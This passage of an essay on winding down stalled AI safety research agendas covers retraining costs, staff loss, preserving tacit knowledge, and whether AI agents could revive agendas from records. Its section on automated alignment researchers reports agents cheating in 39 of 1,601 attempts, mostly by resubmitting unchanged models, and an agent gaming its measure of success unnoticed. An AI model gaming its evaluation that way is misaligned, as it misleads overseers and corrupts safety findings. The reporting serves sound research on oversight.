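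If only 30% carries over, the first year is worth 0.18. Suppose the researcher stays at that level for two years while retraining and is then fully productive. The move is worth an average of 0.32 a year over three years and 0.39 over four, so it is worthwhile only if the work will matter for a little over three years. Raising the chance of staying in the field from 60% to 80% would reduce that minimum to about two and a half years. Before ending an agenda, a funder with short timelines therefore needs to estimate how much the staff would have to relearn and how many would leave.

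### The price of a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to change what scientists study. Most applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) propose their own topics, but the agency also sets money aside for calls on topics it chooses, often to fill gaps in what it funds. Myers used a text-matching algorithm to measure how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications. He compared how strongly a more similar topic and a larger budget attracted applicants.

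Scientists wanted about four times as much expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their past work. This is an extra $1 million a year, according to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The change of topic is small. In an example from Myers's appendix, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A topic about one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

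Part of the cost is equipment, since single items in a biomedical laboratory often cost over $100,000. The rest comes from specialised knowledge and scientists' preferences about what to work on. Myers also found that the benefits of targeted research may more than offset its extra cost, because the scientists who pursue targeted grants tend to be more productive.

The fourfold figure is a poor guide to a wind-down. Myers measured how much money it took to draw researchers away from work they could still get funded. NIH applicants could ignore a call and seek an ordinary grant for their own topic, but a researcher whose main funder has left may not have that option. Many safety researchers also own no equipment. The competing offer is often a company salary, which a larger research budget does not match unless the researcher can take some of it as pay.

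His result is more useful to a funder who hopes to avoid a wind-down by announcing grants for something better. If the stalled agenda still has money, a modest call for proposals will probably attract few of its researchers, mainly those whose work was already close to the call's topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

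It therefore makes sense to look first for work close to what the researchers already do. High-energy physicists seem to do this unprompted. According to *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), they shift between topics in ways that limit how much they have to learn. Someone who has trained autoencoders can move to another method of studying a model's internal activity much more easily than to AI policy.

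### Mathematicians who changed fields

The best evidence on theorists comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, left after 1992, and around a third settled in the United States. The emigrants were concentrated in certain fields, such as differential equations, so some American mathematicians had many new competitors and others had almost none. *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) follows both groups through 711,497 papers that American mathematicians published between 1940 and 2009.

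American mathematicians who had started in the ten most Soviet fields began to leave them. Before the influx, 30% to 35% of their later papers were in other fields, and by 2005 about half were. Compared with other mathematicians, they became about 12 percentage points more likely to publish outside the group of fields where they had started.

Mathematicians took longer to publish when they changed fields, and the delay grew after 1992. Before then, a mathematician's first paper outside the Soviet-style fields appeared 2.3 years after the previous paper, compared with 0.8 years between two papers within them. After 1992, the gap before the first outside paper was 5.1 years. For moves in the opposite direction, the gap rose from 2.2 to 3.4 years. After Borjas and Doran adjusted for differences between people and years, the gap had still grown by about a year more for those leaving the Soviet-style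 fields. They think crowding may explain this, because many people were trying to enter the same areas at once.

Agent foundations resembles this case more closely than the other agendas, since its researchers also prove theorems and need little equipment. But a professor could keep the same post and salary while learning a new field, which a researcher on an expired grant can't do. The time to a published paper also overstates the time to a useful contribution in AI safety, where people post results quickly. AI tools may now help researchers learn a new field faster, too. Even so, a 2.3-year gap would use up most of the time for a funder who thinks only three years are left.

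A funder can partly prevent crowding. If twelve people leave one agenda for the most fashionable alternative, they will compete for the same mentors and jobs, so the funder should help them find several destinations.

The most prolific mathematicians, roughly the top 1%, hardly moved. Borjas and Doran think these mathematicians gained most from having talented newcomers nearby. A stalled agenda attracts few newcomers, so its best researchers have less reason to stay than the mathematicians had.

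### What a gap in funding does to staff

A wind-down can also drive people out of research altogether. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied the NIH's main research grant, which laboratories must apply to renew every four to five years. Among successful renewals, it compared laboratories whose new money came more than 30 days late with similar ones that had no gap. More than a fifth of renewed grants between 2005 and 2018 had such a gap. The study used university payrolls and tax records to follow everyone the grants had paid, from professors to technicians.

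In laboratories with only one of these grants, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of the people pushed out of US employment had apparently left the country, and most published less afterwards. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than people in laboratories without a gap.

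Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers suffered most, with a rise of 6.1 percentage points. The gap had no detectable effect on the jobs of professors or of staff in laboratories with several grants. Gaps longer than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so most of the damage happened early. An earlier paper by Tham, which the research-data institute IRIS summarises, suggests this is because laboratories cut their spending by half around a gap, and by over 90% in the worst month, mostly by paying less to staff. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already started another job by the time the money arrived.

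The absolute numbers are small. An extra 3 percentage points means about one more departure for every three teams of 12. But these laboratories eventually got their money, and reviewers had judged their work worth continuing, so a permanent end to funding would presumably drive out more people.

The loss of earnings probably doesn't apply to AI safety, because a researcher who can train large models may well earn more in industry than on a grant. But that makes leaving easier, so the loss to research could be larger. The protection from a second grant is more likely to apply. Many safety organisations depend on Coefficient for most of their income, as these laboratories depended on a single grant. Their junior staff are at risk if a renewal comes late, even when nobody has decided to end the funding.

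### Three teams in AI safety

When MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024, a commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked how the team's researchers were "going to eat". Demski, at least, found funding without changing subject. He wrote that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly what he had been doing.

In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski reported that grants and donations had paid for his work in 2025 and would cover 2026, and he asked for money for 2027. He had mentored four people in the spring of 2025, and two of them became co-authors of a paper he had drafted the year before on when an agent can trust its future self. His next paper, which he called an incremental improvement, dropped the assumption that an agent knows exactly which actions will change it and how. MATS also lists him as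 a research scientist at AFFINE.

After the wind-down, MIRI no longer had to pay for or manage the research, but Demski did not move to another agenda, and agent foundations lost much of his time for half a year. He did gain some freedom, and planned to work more openly after secretive work at MIRI had left him feeling burned out.

MIRI kept at least one person who works on such questions. Its team page still listed Sam Eisenstat under research in 2026, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and Demski wrote that most of his hope for the research came from Eisenstat's theory of concepts. Demski was already well known when he lost his job. A junior researcher without the reputation to raise money might have had to leave, as the trainees in the NIH study did.

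Google DeepMind's interpretability team stayed together when it turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to practical tasks, and nobody had to find a new employer or apply for a grant. Much of the team's skill applied across interpretability, and the new tasks still needed people who could train a probe and compare it fairly with a simpler method. The team's leaders had run the disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders themselves, so they already had a reason to change direction. A team whose funder orders the change may be much less willing.

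Resolution gained researchers without winding anything down. Its founders came from Britain's AI Security Institute and Timaeus and had already worked together. Irving continued to work on debate, and the Timaeus group kept its interest in the theory of how networks learn. Because people stayed with their subjects, most of their agenda-specific skills remained useful and nobody needed years to retrain. Coefficient paid for them to work in one place, which is much easier for a funder to arrange than a change of topic.

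The institute still lost experienced people. If Irving is right that an extra safety researcher adds more in government than in an AI company, that loss was a substantial drawback of Resolution that the $160 million does not include.

### Is a job at an AI company a gain or a loss?

Many redeployed researchers will join AI companies, which pay well and need their skills. Safety researchers there can study unreleased models and may be able to get faults fixed before anyone outside the company hears of them. Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much of its time on urgent problems like these.

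People who have left such jobs describe the drawbacks. Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling superintelligent AI, complained when he resigned in 2024 that the team had struggled to get computing power. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (MIRI, 2024). OpenAI disbanded the team after Leike and his co-leader left. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left for the nonprofit sector, where he expected more independence and more freedom to publish, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI and his AGI readiness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

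OpenAI had also made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing their shares. It later told them it would not enforce these agreements. If researchers can't say what they saw, outside funders lose one of the few ways to learn that a company has found that a method doesn't work.

A company can also end a safety team without dismissing anyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team, which promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting everyone, had seven employees, and that OpenAI moved them to other teams. Their salaries continued, but a transfer like this keeps people in safety work only if their new work is also about safety.

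The dispute over whether researchers should move to AI companies is partly about their agendas. An interpretability researcher who needs access to the internals of the strongest models will often do more good in a company than on a small grant outside. Someone working on agent foundations doesn't need that access, and would lose independence and gain little except pay. In both cases, the value of the move depends on what the person will be working on a year later. To judge whether a wind-down helped, a funder should ask former staff what they are working on a year after the move, and should not count those who moved to product work as redeployed.

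### Will believers work well on something else?

Some researchers can change agendas easily, but others chose theirs because they think it is the only one that could work. If a funder pays these researchers to work on something else, they may do it half-heartedly and keep returning to the old problem.

Studies of other sciences give some support to both hopes and fears about researchers changing topics. The literature reviewed in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) suggests that many researchers make bold changes only when clear evidence or a lack of progress forces them to. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists changed topics less than others in the first 12 years of their careers but more later. This doesn't show that early changes do harm, since a young scientist may change topics because the first one is going badly.

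*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared researchers with themselves over time. When they specialised one standard deviation more, their papers received about 26% more citations, but this gain shrank with experience. An established researcher may therefore lose less by broadening out than a new one. But citations are a poor measure of how much research contributes to safety, and a specialist in a refuted agenda can still get many from other specialists.

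Conviction probably matters more than age. The DeepMind team had watched its own predictions fail, while Demski had seen nothing that refuted his agenda. MIRI's leaders objected mainly that his work would come too late. Researchers who share a funder's doubts about the science have a reason to switch, but those who hear only that time is short may answer, perhaps correctly, that the work is still the best thing they personally can do. A funder should expect far fewer researchers to switch when it ends an agenda for lack of time than when they have seen the agenda fail themselves.

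MIRI's leaders were probably wise not to give Demski's team a new focus, given how he used his freedom. A funder can offer people money for other work, but it shouldn't assume they will accept when it estimates what a wind-down will free up.

### Funding people instead of agendas

One proposed solution is to choose good researchers, pay them for five years and let them decide what to study. They could then leave a stalled agenda as soon as they lost faith in it, without risking their salaries, and would have less reason to hide bad news. Tham and colleagues note that theory and evidence suggest stable funding that tolerates failure encourages people to take more risks, although it is unclear how far this holds in science.

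Personal grants work best for theory, where one person can make progress alone and change direction easily. They work less well for an agenda that needs a team and a large computing budget, because five people with personal grants may choose five different problems. Someone must then decide which problem gets the computing budget, which again means choosing between agendas.

Personal grants also leave the decision to stop with the researcher, who has the most to lose from stopping. The researcher usually knows the work better than a busy grantmaker does. But a researcher with a five-year grant who still believes in an agenda may spend all five years on it, even if everyone else considers it refuted. When the grant ends, the funder must judge whether the researcher is good, which is hard to do without judging the research.

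Funding researchers rather than projects makes it easier for them to leave an agenda, but funders still have to decide whether the agenda has stalled. A funder could guarantee a researcher's salary for several years and separately review the agenda's larger costs, such as computing and new staff, so that the researcher would keep their job if the project ended.

### Fellowships, bridge salaries and retraining

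A funder can offer three kinds of help to researchers whose agenda has already ended. A fellowship pays a researcher to work on a problem of their choice. A bridge salary supports a researcher between grants when the next one is likely but late. Retraining pays a researcher to learn a new area, usually with a mentor. The costs below are illustrative and assume a salary of $150,000 and, for retraining, a tenth of a mentor's time.

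| Support | Length | Cost per person | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 2 years | $300,000 | Proven researchers with their own ideas | They may carry on with the old agenda |
| Bridge salary | 2 months | $25,000 | Junior staff with a next post in sight | The next post may not come |
| Retraining | 1 year | $165,000 | People whose skill is mostly general | A year may not be enough |

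Bridge salaries are common enough in the field to have a name. In April 2026 a grantmaker on Manifund, a site that lets individuals direct donors' money to projects, gave Lyptus Research two grants of bridge funding, for $100,000 and $50,000. At the salary assumed here, together they would pay three people for four months.

The value of bridge funding depends on how many people it keeps. If finding and training a replacement would cost $300,000, then $25,000 of bridge funding pays for itself when it raises the chance that someone stays by about 8 percentage points. In the NIH study, funding gaps raised departures by 3 points among all staff and 6 among trainees. On those figures, bridge funding falls well short of paying for itself for the average employee but comes close for a trainee. It could well pay for itself in AI safety, where industry jobs are easier to find. The money has to arrive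 before the gap begins, because gaps of one to three months did as much harm in the NIH study as longer ones.

Fellowships are the most expensive choice, and they can defeat the purpose of a wind-down. A funder that ends an agenda because it thinks the idea is refuted, then gives the agenda's leader a fellowship to study anything, may pay for two more years of the same work. That would be reasonable if the funder had ended the agenda only because a full team cost too much. Otherwise, the funder could restrict the fellowship to new topics, though it might then attract only people who were ready to leave the agenda anyway.

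Retraining suits an engineer better than someone whose expertise is mostly in one theory. The mathematicians' delays suggest that a theorist may need more than a year to become productive in a distant field, so a funder who pays for one year should choose a field close to the theorist's own or expect to pay for another year.

Newcomers to a field also have trouble getting in. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who applied for a doctorate in a new discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. But it found suggestive evidence that the admissions disadvantage was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a referee who published in the new discipline. A grantmaker who knows people in many agendas can arrange for a departing researcher to spend a month on a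 joint project with someone in another agenda. That costs far less than a year's retraining and gives the researcher a referee the next employer will trust.

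## What must be preserved for an agenda to be revived

When researchers leave an agenda, they take much of what a new team would need to restart it. Some of their knowledge is in papers and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and often cannot. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. If an agenda depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a funder who pays only to store its documents may later find that nobody can use them.

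### Lasers, bombs and airliners

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Someone who had built one before could build the simplest version in a few days, and the equipment cost £500 to £2,000. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He met nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked there.

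A circuit diagram for a laser did not show how short one wire had to be. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explained that people who worked from the diagram naturally put a heavy electrical component on the bench, which made the wire to the laser too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a frame that held the component close to the laser.

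Scientists could have written down some of what was missing, but the laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Other details went unrecorded because nobody yet knew they mattered. Once somebody understood the problem with the wire, a sentence was enough to explain it. Collins also mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory was using it to build a laser, though the staff first telephoned the authors to check the measurements.

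Funders can therefore save part of this knowledge by paying for candid, detailed records before the researchers leave. These records should include raw material as well as summaries. For example, a photograph of a working laser would have shown the short wire even if the photographer saw no reason to mention it.

In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). Producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, so missing know-how doesn't account for all four years.

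Mackenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who had computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that they still needed human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained. Mackenzie and Spinardi argued that if these designers died without training successors, later generations would have to go through something like the original invention again. That is a prediction, and the Soviet copy did eventually work. Good records may make a revival possible but not fast, which is a serious limitation for a funder who expects advanced AI soon. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

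Aircraft factories usually need fewer hours of work for each successive plane as they gain experience. In 2000 Lanier Benkard estimated from Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner that the company lost almost 40% of this experience each year. Lockheed presumably kept its drawings and manuals throughout, so if the estimate is right, paper records did not prevent the loss.

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports that Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski disputed the size of the effect. After accounting for strikes and parts shortages, they found that forgetting mattered much less. Supervisors had kept the factories running during strikes, and costs rose only slightly before returning to normal. If Kleiner and his colleagues are right, a few people who stay can preserve most of what an organisation knows. But a dormant agenda may have to wait for years, much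 longer than a typical strike.

### How well each part of an agenda keeps

Much AI safety research is software, which is easier to preserve than a laser because a copy of a program includes details its author never noticed. It is less clear how well theory can be preserved. Collins argued that even algebra rests partly on unwritten rules, but he studied only experimenters. Someone new to agent foundations might follow every proof without learning why the researchers chose their definitions, or which open problem is worth a year of work.

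The costs below are illustrative and again assume a salary of $150,000.

| What to preserve | How well it keeps | Method | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems and proofs | Very well | Write out every definition and assumption | $20,000 |
| Code and trained models | A few years without care | Package a working copy, then maintain the software | $15,000, then $20,000 a year |
| Datasets | Well, if users know their flaws | Record sources, permissions and known faults | $5,000 |
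| Negative results | Badly, because many go unpublished | Closing report | $30,000 |
| Reasons for abandoning approaches | Badly, because memories fade | Recorded interviews with ten researchers | $10,000 |
| Sense of which problems are promising | Only in people | One retained expert, one day a week | $30,000 a year |

Everything in the table would cost $80,000 at the start and $50,000 a year afterwards. In the earlier examples, keeping an agenda dormant cost $200,000 a year.

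Google DeepMind's account of its disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders is a good model for a closing report. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues included work they did not think suitable for a paper. They described several ways of training autoencoders on chat data that made little difference, and recommended the simplest. They gave more than one explanation for the poor results, and said what kind of progress might lead them to resume this research. A later team could avoid the same dead ends and judge whether that progress had been made.

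A test that an agenda fails is also worth preserving, because anyone who claims to have revived the agenda could begin with it. Smith and colleagues had planned to use their test to measure later progress if the autoencoders did badly on it, as other researchers had done with an experiment on removing knowledge from models.

Closing reports can mislead if the researchers stopped checking too early. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers compared them with a stronger simple method, and the advantage disappeared. A report written before that comparison would have recorded a success. The funder should ask which simple alternatives the team tried and how hard it tried to make them work.

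Interviews can bring out reasons that people would not put in a report, but the interviewer needs to know the subject. Collins had to ask detailed technical questions before he learned that laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. If the work is secret, the funder can keep the recordings private for some years. MIRI could do this with interviews about its 2017 programme, whose failure outsiders still can't explain.

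The retained expert should keep working on the subject, because an expert who stops practicing will gradually forget it. Mentoring a newcomer one day a week keeps the expert in practice and passes some of the skill to a second person, much as the laser builders learned from people who had already built a laser.

### Gemma Scope 2 and Arbital

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, but released a large new collection of them that December. The collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers all sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion parameters. It also contains transcoders, related networks that imitate a step in a model's calculations. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team said that fundamental research on such tools was still a lower priority, but that it hoped the tools would be useful to others.

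Few outside groups could have afforded to make the collection of tools, which involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte a month, storing that much data would cost $2.2 million a month. A trillion parameters, at four bytes each, take up four terabytes and would cost $80 a month to store. A funder can therefore preserve the finished tools for almost nothing, even when making them again would be very expensive.

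Others soon began to use the collection. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the website Neuronpedia had put up many of the pages for browsing the new features by late January 2026. DeepMind also said that ARENA, an AI safety training course, would update its material to use them. A course can teach practical skills that the files do not contain.

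Hosting and teaching are weaker evidence of value than research findings. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, has a better record of contributing to findings. Google DeepMind says it enabled research on why models hallucinate, how to uncover secret knowledge in a model, and how to train safer models. The quality of such outside research encouraged the team to make the second release, according to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*.

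The files also depend on software that other people maintain. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the download page for one of the models, gives instructions for loading that model with a library called SAELens. If people stopped maintaining SAELens, the trained networks would survive but become harder to use.

A preserved tool may still be unsound. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on an artificial problem with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. Public tools are useful even if such criticism is right, because people outside the original team can test them and find out why they fail.

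Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, is an example of preserved writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI used it to describe many alignment problems and explain why he thought simple solutions would fail. Its developers stopped work in 2017, and the site gradually became slow and unreliable. In 2025 the team that runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish, worked with MIRI to move the public articles into LessWrong's wiki.

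That wiki also collects current posts by subject, so people are using the articles as a reference again, though looking up an old problem is much less than resuming research on it. Written explanations are among the cheapest things to preserve, yet these spent years on a failing site before somebody moved them. A funder can avoid this by choosing a long-term host during the wind-down and giving others permission to copy the material.

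### Can AI agents work from the records?

If AI agents could restart an agenda from its records, funders would have less need to retain people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could do one kind of alignment research, reducing ten known failures in small open models. These failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and leaking private information.

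For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. They shared their results and could build on one another's code, but they were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

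Each failure had three to five public tests. On each test, a method closed a share (s − b) / (1 − b) of the gap to a perfect score of 1, where b was the model's score before training and s its score afterwards. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve the score on every test. With two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, and one that failed to improve either score would get zero. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

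The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to devise methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

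The experiment also provides some evidence about the value of written records. The agents began every attempt in a fresh session, so they relied on the survey, notes from their earlier attempts, the shared results and new web searches. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from the work on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When they stopped the agents from reading one another's results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly due to chance. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results. For work like this, a good written survey may be worth more than a retained expert.

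However, the agents mostly followed the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published technique. Agents might therefore ignore an abandoned agenda if most recent papers about it were critical. A funder who wanted to revive such an agenda would have to ask for it specifically. A closing report would help more if it also listed the approaches its authors still thought worth trying.

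Someone also has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a case in which a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the measure of success. Agents could use the same tricks to make an agenda look worth reviving when it isn't, so the original team should leave behind at least one unpublished test.

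A funder can afford to have AI agents test an agenda's records before its staff leave. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including model training, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. At that rate, a funder could pay $4,400 for agents to spend 200 hours trying to reproduce the agenda's main result from its records alone. The researchers could still add what was missing wherever the agents got stuck.

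### Theory without a clear measure

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that people can measure. Their agents could try many ideas because testing each one took about half an hour of training and produced a score. Work on sparse autoencoders can meet these conditions, since trained models are available and DeepMind's probing task produces a score.

The theory of debate is partly suitable. Since 2020, researchers have been able to state its main problem precisely, which is to find rules that let an honest debater with realistic computing power beat a dishonest one. A program could check a proof that a set of rules does this. People would still have to decide whether the proof's assumptions fit real arguments, such as the requirement in prover-estimator debate that arguments be stable.

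Agent foundations is the hardest of these agendas to revive this way, because much of the work is finding the right question. Suppose an agent proves a theorem about when an AI can trust its future self. The proof may be correct but useless if its definition of trust leaves out what matters. No score would reveal the mistake, and in *TASTE* even the best model was only modestly better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

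*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if no AI sabotages the research, automated work on tasks that are hard to supervise could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it was not. This is worse than an agenda that openly fails, because people would act on the result.

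A funder who used AI agents to revive a theoretical agenda might receive hundreds of pages of plausible mathematics and have nobody who can judge it. For theoretical work, a retained expert may therefore be most useful as a judge of what the agents produce. That expert could be wrong, so the funder should pay for a second opinion before relying on a surprising result.

### When rebuilding becomes cheaper

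In the earlier maintenance example, rebuilding a scrapped agenda cost $4M and restarting a maintained one cost $1M, so maintenance saved $3M if the agenda was revived. At a 10% yearly chance of revival, maintenance was worth $0.3M a year and cost $0.2M.

If agents cut the cost of rebuilding an agenda to $2.5M, having maintained it saves only $1.5M when it is revived. At a 10% annual chance of revival, upkeep is then worth $0.15M a year, which no longer covers its cost. The chance would have to be above about 13% for upkeep to pay for itself. Agents might also make a maintained agenda cheaper to restart, but at a 10% chance, the restart cost would have to fall from $1M to below $0.5M for upkeep to pay for itself again.

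Good records also become more valuable when agents, rather than a human team, would rebuild the agenda. Suppose agents can rebuild it for $2.5M with good records but need $3.5M without them. The records then save $1M, so spending $80,000 on them is worthwhile if the total chance of a revival, over all future years, is above 8%. If the same records would save a human team only $400,000, because the team would still have to learn the tacit skills, the chance would need to be above 20%.

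The funder can also drop the more expensive parts of maintenance and keep the cheaper ones. If agents can repair old software when it is needed, the funder has little reason to spend $20,000 a year keeping it up to date. With a 10% chance of revival each year, retaining an expert for $30,000 a year is worthwhile if the expert would save more than $300,000 when the agenda is revived. Savings that large are more likely for agent foundations than for sparse autoencoders, which have public tools and measurable results.

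The funder must pay for the records before the researchers leave and forget the details. It can wait to pay for agents until a revival looks worthwhile, when they will probably be cheaper and better.
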